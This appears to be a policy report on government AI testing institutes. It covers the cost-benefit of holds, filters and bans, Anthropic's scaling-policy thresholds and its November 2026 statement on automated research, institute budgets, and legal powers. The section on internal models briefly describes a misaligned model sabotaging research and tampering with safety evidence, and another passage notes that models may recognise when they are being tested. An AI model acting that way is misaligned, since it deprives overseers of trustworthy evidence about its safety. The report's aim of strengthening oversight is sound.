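Suppose a dangerous model would do $200 million of harm. An extra filter prevents half the harm and costs $5 million, mostly because it also blocks harmless requests. A four-week hold for proper repairs prevents three quarters of the harm and costs $20 million. A permanent ban prevents all of it but gives up a model worth $300 million. The table shows the expected harm each step prevents, minus its cost, in millions of dollars.

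| Step | After a flag (47%) | After a pass (2%) | After a pass with weak elicitation (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra filter | +42 | −3 | +2 |
| Four-week hold and repair | +51 | −16 | −10 |
| Permanent ban | −206 | −295 | −286 |

After a flag, the hold is the best choice and the ban is by far the worst. The hold is justified even though the model is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The last column also shows why poor elicitation matters to a regulator. The filter is worth adding after a pass on a weak test but not after a pass on a good one, so a government that treats every pass alike will skip a precaution it should have taken.

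A ban would be better than the four-week hold only if the dangerous model would do more than about $2.4 billion of harm, 12 times as much as in the example. Some of the harms these institutes test for, such as a pandemic, could be far larger. A ban can be justified in such cases, but the argument for it depends mainly on estimates of the harm, which are even less certain than the test results.

A regulator can also pay for a second test. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 64 of the 80 dangerous models and nine of the 90 harmless ones. A model flagged twice would then have an 88 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one that was flagged and then passed would have a 16 per cent chance. Real tests tend to share some of their mistakes, so a second one would usually provide less information than this. Running it could still be the best use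 of the first week of a hold.

The developer may do the same calculation and reach a different answer, because it pays most of the cost of a delay but suffers only part of the harm. If it bore a tenth of the $200 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, the hold would save it $7 million and cost it $20 million. Even the filter would save the developer slightly less than it cost. A rational company that accepted all the institute's findings would therefore release the model unchanged. I think this is the main weakness of relying on advice alone, and better tests wouldn't fix it.

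### How safety frameworks link thresholds to action

Developers set most existing thresholds themselves, in their safety frameworks. The link between a threshold and an action can loosen from one version of a framework to the next, as it did in Anthropic's.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to apply two named standards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model's weights, to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

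In February 2026, Anthropic announced a rewritten policy that separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026). The table lists the policy's four thresholds in shortened form.

| A model that can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
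|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present protections, such as classifiers and vetted access | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded groups |
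| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Argue convincingly that it won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Log and monitor all critical development work, fund ambitious security research, and get outside review | Make a convincing case that covers state-backed thieves, malicious staff and the model's own goals |

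The items in the right-hand column are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development in only two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, when pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice open.

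The new policy also requires a developer to make a strong argument that the risk is low, instead of implementing a list of specified controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models. The change suits a technology whose dangers keep changing, but the company admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

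For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does in response. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case depends heavily on the claim that a model adds little to the risk other companies already create. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside evaluations count as evidence in Anthropic's Risk Reports, but an institute's finding doesn't trigger any action by itself.

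### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

Deciding whether a developer has met the threshold for automated research can depend heavily on judgement. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording had changed over the previous two weeks.

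There are two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year.

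In August Anthropic had told the public that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. In Anthropic's illustration, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. I doubt anyone can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

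METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. So people with the same private evidence mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

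On 26 October Anthropic warned in its first public prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold. The announcement a day later was compatible with that statement because it concerned the company's overall pace rather than a single model, but a reader who saw only the system card would have got the wrong impression.

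Developers have good reason to consider forecasts as well as test results, because benchmark scores arrive only after the research that produced them. A developer that waits for a clear trend in the scores may find that its models have been speeding up their own development for months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Zinner notes that the removed evidence included forecasts for future models, and that the prospectus doesn't name the models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or a date. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against caution, but it still leaves the public unable to check the decision.

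Someone has to judge whether Anthropic's threshold has been crossed. A speed limit works because the driver and the police can read the same number, but this threshold is closer to the criteria a doctor uses to admit a patient to hospital. Those criteria rule out some decisions and show what a good reason would look like, but two competent doctors can still disagree. A threshold of this kind can settle in advance what must happen after the decision, but the decision itself still depends on judgment.

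A few rules could limit that person's freedom. A forecast could justify introducing safeguards early, but never postponing them after a model has been observed crossing the threshold. An outside evaluator with full access could have the power to declare the threshold met without the company's agreement. The company could also give that evaluator its forecast, with dates and probabilities, so that someone could check a year later whether its judgement was good.

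Meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to the monitoring, security research and outside review in the table, along with alignment checks and better internal attacks on its safeguards, but none of these measures requires a pause. Anthropic had already finished some of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, about three months early.

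Yet on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. He said no particular incident had prompted it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay in training, but Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in general releases. In either case, the chief executive chose to take the largest visible step, and the listed plans did not require it.

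### Objections and replies

Critics of binding results often argue that the science is too undeveloped to set pass marks, and Anthropic's history supports them. In 2024 it dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and its thresholds, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. The problem remained in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A personal blog post on security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research are no longer informative because models do too well on them.

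This objection is convincing against banning a model because of one score, but much weaker against a short hold, which can be worthwhile even when the model is probably harmless. Refusing to act until the science improves means treating every model as safe in the meantime. The sensible response to a poor test is to attach milder and more easily reversed consequences to its results.

Developers can also game fixed tests. If a law named a particular benchmark, developers would train their models to do well on it, or badly if a high score counted against them. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them first. A law could avoid these problems by defining the danger and letting the institute choose the test, much as exam boards publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret.

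Withholding the test questions gives testers more discretion, and a developer can no longer be certain beforehand that its model will pass. I think those drawbacks are worth accepting for tests of hacking and biology, where a model has to show a real skill. Withholding the questions helps less with tests of behaviour, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it hasn't seen them before.

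Making test results binding might also end companies' candid cooperation with testers. A company that feared a ban might hand over only what the law required, slowly and through its lawyers, so testers would know less despite having more authority.

Voluntary cooperation also has limits. Anthropic declined to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and it decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. A government could reduce the conflict by making access compulsory while keeping the team that helps a developer find weaknesses separate from the officials who decide on a release. Testers could also tell the developer about a jailbreak immediately and give it time to fix the problem before the finding counted against it. Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, which would make it harder for companies to withhold information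 selectively. Some loss of goodwill still seems likely. It would matter most in the first years, when the institutes depend on developers to teach them how the newest systems work.

Anthropic used the competitive objection to justify rewriting its policy. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

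A rule that applied to every developer in a country would remove most of the problem there. Such a rule has some support. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first proposal in September. The Chamber of Progress, a technology coalition, has asked the next Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

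Foreign developers are harder to deal with, because a national rule wouldn't bind them and the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. But a hold on release shortens that lead less than a delay in training does, because the company can continue its research and rivals don't get the model's weights. Even with a training delay, Amodei wrote, continuing smaller experiments would let Anthropic recover some of its six weeks, though far from all. Foreign competition is therefore a strong objection to long or repeated pauses in development, but a fairly weak one to four weeks of repairs before a launch.

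The argument about rivals can also justify too much. If five companies each release a risky model, each can truthfully say that the other four would have created most of the risk anyway. Only a body responsible for all five has to count the total risk. Anthropic permits this reasoning but requires extra approval and more disclosure before relying on it.

People who want legal duties object that voluntary promises give way under commercial pressure. Amodei (2026) accepts part of this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In February, Anthropic replaced its policy's promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards with a set of plans and recommendations. This withdrew the company's most demanding promise before anyone had tested it in a crisis. Anthropic changed the policy four more times between April and July 2026,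 but most of those changes were small, and one gave the trust more power over outside reviews.

A developer can also break a promise without meaning to. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to the same blog post on security. An outside inspector might have found the gap sooner.

The six-week delay, however, is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. But one good day on the stock market doesn't show what would happen if a delay lasted six months and a rival took the company's customers. There is little evidence that companies would keep their promises if doing so lost them a lot of money, and that is the best reason for a government to make at least a few of these promises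 binding while companies still say they want to keep them.

### Models that stay inside the company

Rules about release don't cover a developer's own use of a model, which can go on for months before the public sees it, or without any release at all. Staff may give such a model access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of its successors. In its policy, Anthropic identifies this kind of use as the most likely setting for dangerous sabotage in the near term. A misaligned model could influence how the next model is trained and tamper with the evidence people use to decide whether either model is safe.

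Halden, the invented company from earlier, plans to release its model Tern six weeks after training ends and gives the institute the last three of those weeks for testing. If Halden starts using Tern to develop its next model as soon as training ends, Tern will have been doing that work for three weeks before the first government test. If the institute then found that Tern sabotages research, Halden would have to check everything Tern had worked on, even if it delayed the public release.

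Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. In Halden's case, a 14-day wait would let Tern start that work a week before the institute's tests began, while a 60-day wait would delay it until 18 days after they ended. Anthropic's wait gives its own researchers some time to study a model but would be of little use to an institute that received the model on Halden's schedule.

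The wait would cover only work meant to make future models more capable, so a company could still use the new model for safety research. That seems right in principle but would be difficult to police, because a better tool for finding errors in training code, for example, helps with both. An inspector would need access to internal records to see what the model had been doing. The logs that Anthropic plans to keep of all critical development work could serve this purpose if outsiders were allowed to examine them.

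Some outside scrutiny of internal models already exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before the company starts using a model internally.

Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, not when staff begin using the model, so the deadline, like the November threshold, depends on the company's own judgement.

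All four answers can apply to internal use, but each has to take effect earlier. An institute that only gives advice would need the model when training ends, not shortly before launch. A duty to publish would have to cover unannounced models, perhaps with a confidential version for the government. Thresholds would have to trigger limits on what a model may do inside the company, such as changing training code without a person's review. Approval would have to come before the model starts that work.

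Anthropic has begun to treat the pace of AI research as a separate problem from the release of dangerous models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on pace by mid-January 2027. A government that regulates only releases could make the pace problem worse. If releasing a model brings tests, delays and publicity but using it privately does not, a developer has a reason to keep its most capable model private and use it to help build the next one.

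## How much money and staff does testing need?

A government needs an institute with enough money to test properly, whatever it wants developers to do with the results. UK AISI has £66 million a year. CAISI has $10 million, roughly a ninth as much, and estimates of what it needs range from $26 million to $100 million.

### The British and American budgets

The £66 million figure comes from the AI Security Institute's website, which also gives a technical staff of more than 100. Other employees work on policy, operations and strategy. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it avoids some of the cost of renting computers.

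On 24 October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would raise the institute's budget to £106 million a year if spread evenly over three years, or to £90 million a year if spread over five.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the financial year that ended in September 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST could have spent less than that on CAISI, because the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

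CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. The loan covered the 2025 and 2026 financial years, so it added about $5 million a year and brought CAISI's budget to $15 million. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) presented the money as support for the institute's growth. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* gives a narrower purpose, helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, and records that NIST has committed $6.2 million of the total.

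Reports of the budget gap between the two institutes differ mainly because some count the loan and others don't. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the new £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times the American institute's $15 million with the loan included, which matches the "almost six times" that Transformer reported in July. Without the loan, it is 8.9 times $10 million, or 8 times the $11 million that NIST uses as CAISI's base in its budget documents. ABC News put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one in November. The two years of the loan were over by then, so the larger gap better describes the present.

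The American headcount is less certain, but CAISI probably has a few dozen people. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. NIST's official figures cover its whole AI programme, which had 93 posts in the 2026 financial year.

The think tank IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This comparison overstates the practical gap, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

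### What the money buys

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* is the most detailed public account of an institute's costs. NIST requests $16 million on top of CAISI's $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. The table shows how NIST would spend the increase.

| Item | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and outside services | 6.0 | 37% |
| Pay and benefits for new staff | 5.1 | 32% |
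| Equipment and supplies | 2.1 | 13% |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | 1.9 | 12% |
| Grants | 0.8 | 5% |
| Travel, transport and printing | 0.1 | 1% |

The money would create 34 posts. NIST budgeted for three quarters of a year's pay because hiring takes time. The posts include five evaluation scientists, two cyber-attack specialists and three administrators. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical threats, but none of the posts has the title of biologist or chemist. It would presumably keep relying on other agencies for much of that knowledge.

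Most of the specialist posts pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and estimates that each specialist would cost about $350,000 including benefits and other operating costs. It thinks senior researchers would need more than the scale allows. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted CAISSI to recruit them for "tours of duty" of a few years in government.

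Short postings are probably the only way to get some of these people. UK AISI has done well by hiring from developers, and its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. But a tester who expects to work for a developer in two years has a reason to avoid annoying potential employers.

Computing time has been cheap compared with staff. UK AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. At that rate, ten attempts at each of the institute's 70 hacking exercises, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most about $30,000, which is about the cost of employing one specialist for a month.

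Longer tasks could change this quickly, since a model may need billions of tokens for a week's work. Testing one model on a hundred week-long tasks, with ten attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $850,000. IFP sets computing at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year in its larger plan. That would pay for six or seven such tests a year, or more if tokens become cheaper.

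Human uplift studies are expensive because small effects take many volunteers to detect. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 7.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. In the invented test of Tern, the rates were 30 and 55 per cent, which would take about 58 people in each group. If the model raised success only to 42.5 per cent, half the effect, the study would need about 228 in each group. Suppose each volunteer costs $2,000 in pay, supervision and laboratory time. The first study would then cost about $230,000 and the second more than $900,000.

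Neither country's published figures separately list the cost of secure facilities, where staff can handle secret information or dangerous materials. IFP expects CAISSI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, which already have the expertise. Working with another agency saves money, but CAISSI could have to wait for that agency to find time to test a model due out in three weeks.

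### The cost of one evaluation

NIST expects to publish four evaluation reports in 2027 on its present budget and eight with the increase. That is an average of $2.75 million of budget per report now and about $3.4 million with the increase. These averages overstate the cost of a single test, because the same budget also pays for standards, research and evaluations that CAISI doesn't publish.

An estimate based on staff time is much lower. CAISSI finished testing GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released it. If ten specialists had worked on nothing else for those 22 days, they would have cost about $210,000 at IFP's rate. The real number of staff isn't public, and this estimate leaves out the work of building the tests.

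Running existing tests on one more model probably costs a few hundred thousand dollars. With a large uplift study or several rounds of attacks on the safeguards, the estimate rises to about $1 million or more. It reaches several million per evaluation if it also includes a share of the cost of building new tests and running the institute.

The cost of testing depends heavily on how often tests need replacing. By May 2026, the best models had become too capable for UK AISI's hacking exercises, which suggests that tests need major changes sooner than IFP expects. IFP assumes that a test, once built, can run for many years without them, so that engineers can move to other work. IFP's larger estimate may be too low, because an institute whose tests become too easy has to keep paying for new ones.

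Even the higher figures are small compared with what developers spend. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in free use of their models to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI. That is three times UK AISI's annual budget and about 27 times CAISSI's, although it probably costs the companies less than that to provide. In November, Anthropic moved 100 or more technical staff to safety and security work. At IFP's rate for government specialists, they would cost at least $35 million a year, and Anthropic probably pays them more.

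An institute doesn't need to match these sums, because it only has to test models, not build them. But it will struggle to keep up if it needs a year to fill 34 posts while a developer can double its safeguards team in a month, as Anthropic did before releasing Fable 5.

### Proposals for a larger American institute

The proposals for CAISSI range from twice its present appropriation to ten times as much.

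| Proposal | Millions of dollars a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 | Passed by a House committee in June 2026 |
| IFP's "limited" institute | 26 | Think-tank estimate |
| Administration's request for 2027 | 27 | Congress had not settled it by late November |
| IFP's "equipped" institute | 84 | Think-tank estimate |
| Draft Great American AI Act | 100 | Not yet introduced in July 2026 |

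The two bills would authorise spending up to a certain amount, but CAISSI would get the money only if Congress also provided it in a separate appropriations law. A bill authorising $100 million could therefore pass and still leave the institute with $10 million.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which stop a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for CAISSI was $20 million. Obernolte also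 withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. That cap could have become an obstacle even with more money.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's request had risen slightly to $28 million by June. The decision now depends on the wider budget. The 2027 financial year began in October, and the government is running on a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). The Senate's version provides $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but doesn't give CAISSI's share (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

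Spending more has plenty of support. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asked Congress to raise funding above present levels, Kratsios agreed that CAISI would benefit, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have backed the $100 million amendment. It is harder to know how much to ask for. IFP published the costs behind both of its plans, and at its rates the larger plan would pay for roughly 185 people and the smaller one for about 57. But IFP based its estimates partly on the staffing of similar bodies, including UK AISI, so they are a better guide to the cost of building an American equivalent than to how much testing is enough.

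The money could also come from related work. CAISI's increase is the only one in NIST's request for 2027, which would cut biotechnology research by $20.4 million, or 35 per cent, and quantum research by $29.5 million. Losing experts in biological measurement could make it harder to test whether AI can help people make biological weapons. IFP suggests moving money from other parts of NIST if Congress doesn't act, which would have the same drawback. It also suggests using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, which could pay for equipment but not for permanent staff.

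### Public money, fees and borrowed staff

Taxpayers pay for most of both institutes' work, but developers could easily afford to pay instead. Eight evaluations a year at $3.4 million each would cost about $27 million, or $5.4 million per company if five large developers split the bill. Charging them seems fair, since they create the need for the tests and profit from the models.

If testing fees were voluntary, a company that disliked its results could decline the next test, so an institute that depended on the fees would have a reason to keep companies happy. Charging per test would also give developers a reason to submit fewer models. A compulsory levy based on company size would avoid both problems, because a company would owe the same amount whatever its results and however many models it submitted. The levy would require a law, and it wouldn't raise money from foreign companies that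 publish their weights, so the public would still have to pay for testing Chinese open-weight models.

Gifts can create the same conflict of interest as fees. The credits donated to the AI Biosecurity Lab are worth up to twice the British government's £100 million contribution. The lab will work on detecting biological threats and doesn't have to judge its donors' models, but ministers who rely on the gift may be slower to criticise OpenAI or Anthropic when UK AISI finds a fault. Anthropic has also promised computing power and technical staff for the American government's tests. Its engineers can improve elicitation because they know how to get the most out of its models, but they shouldn't choose the tests or help interpret the results.

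IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and charities could fund fellowships and joint projects. CAISI's core work would still depend on Congress for funding. This division is sensible, provided that fellows do not test the models of a developer that funds their fellowship.

Borrowing staff from other parts of government is cheaper and raises fewer conflicts. Under existing rules, other agencies can lend CAISI staff free of charge or pay it to evaluate models they want to use. IFP treats both as stopgaps. An agency can recall the staff it lends, usually when it is busiest, and agencies that pay for evaluations will want CAISI to test the products they use before it tests models that might help someone attack a power grid.

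Companies also try to influence public funding. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. The request is legitimate, and the company would get free expert criticism of its models. But a larger public budget wouldn't by itself free an institute from developers' influence, especially if Congress renews the budget every year and developers are among its main supporters.

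### Would more money change what developers do?

UK AISI has much more money than CAISSI, and developers credit it with many more findings. This is evidence that money helps, though the two institutes also differ in how much they publish and how closely they work with companies. Even with its larger budget, UK AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and more money might not have given CAISSI a bigger say in the dispute over Fable 5.

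Transformer concludes that even funding that matched Britain's might not give CAISI the authority to do its job. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the publication that with $20 million CAISI could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The previous section's invented figures illustrate how much the value of testing depends on whether developers act on the findings. Suppose an institute tests 20 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and raising its budget from $15 million to $84 million lets it catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones instead of 40 per cent. It would find 0.8 more dangerous models a year on average. Each four-week hold and repair prevents $150 million of harm and costs $20 million, a net gain of $130 million. If developers acted on every extra finding, the $69 million increase would bring benefits of $104 million a year.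 If they acted on only a quarter, the benefits would be $26 million, less than the increase costs. Developers would have to act on about two thirds of the extra findings for the increase to pay for itself.

That share falls if the harm is greater. With $1 billion at stake per dangerous model instead of $200 million, the increase would be worthwhile even if developers acted on only one extra finding in eight. So doubt about whether developers will act on findings is a good argument against paying for more tests of minor problems, but a weak one against testing for the worst dangers.

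The calculation also leaves out everyone except the developer. IFP bases its case for a larger institute mostly on the government's need to know what is coming. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Earlier and better tests could have given the banks more time to repair their systems, whether or not Anthropic changed anything. Testing open-weight models from China could help in the same way, because a hospital can install security updates if someone warns it in time.

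There is therefore a strong case for raising funding from $10 million to about $27 million even under the present voluntary arrangements, because CAISSI could test more models and warn more people. Most of the benefit of a further increase to $84 million or $100 million depends on early access to closed models and on someone being required to respond to the results. Some hiring should still start before Congress grants those powers, because NIST expects the institute to need until 2029 to reach 12 published reports a year, even if the extra money arrives in 2027. If all hiring waited, CAISSI could spend its first years with a legal right to examine models but too few staff to do it.

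## What legal powers do the institutes have, and which would they need?

UK AISI and CAISI have no legal power over developers. The European Commission, which supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, does have such power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model, fine a developer that refuses, and take a model off the European market.

Governments can grant these powers separately, and the three bodies hold different combinations of them.

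| Power | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| To exist by statute | No | No | Partly |
| To obtain a model | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
| To demand documents | No | No | Yes |
| To publish findings | Yes, within limits agreed with developers | Yes, unless the administration stops it | Yes, except for trade secrets and other confidential information |
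| To require a response | No | No | Yes |
| To delay or withdraw a model | No | No, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval to release one |

Establishing an institute by statute protects it from politicians but gives it no power over companies, so developers could still refuse to let it see their models. The AI Office is closer to the opposite case. The Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, and the office uses strong powers that legally belong to the Commission.

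### The voluntary American system

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with individual companies. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements didn't provide for telling the public about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

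For a time the government had more power over developers. President Biden's order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their safety tests of the largest models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

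On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models have crossed it, but must consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

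The order doesn't name NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, among the bodies for that decision. NIST does have a say in designing the system, through the commerce secretary. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compared the signed order with a draft from May and found that even this role was added late.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. It can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

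The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. If Halden, the invented company from earlier, gave the government the full 30 days with Tern and then gave its partners 14 days, it would release the model 44 days after training ended, two days later than planned.

The benchmarks measure only hacking, so the order doesn't cover a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as skill in biology. The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but can't impose new duties on a company without authority from a statute or the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too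 short to find the risks.

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests, according to the Reuters report *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The official didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic to discuss them the next day. By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered or whether a participating company could also show its model to a foreign government, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

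Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly describes the order as "voluntary in form" while noting how much machinery it creates for reviewing models. The events of June support this view. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed developers considering whether to decline the voluntary tests that the government has other powers it can use.

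But a proper licensing system also protects the applicant, normally through published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The order gives developers none of these, and states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. A company may therefore feel obliged to cooperate without being able to find out what standard its model has to meet.

### The bills in Congress

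Several members of Congress want to put at least part of this system into law. The table shows the last reported step for each of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Main change | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Codify CAISSI | A House committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Codify CAISSI, license private auditors and override many state AI laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
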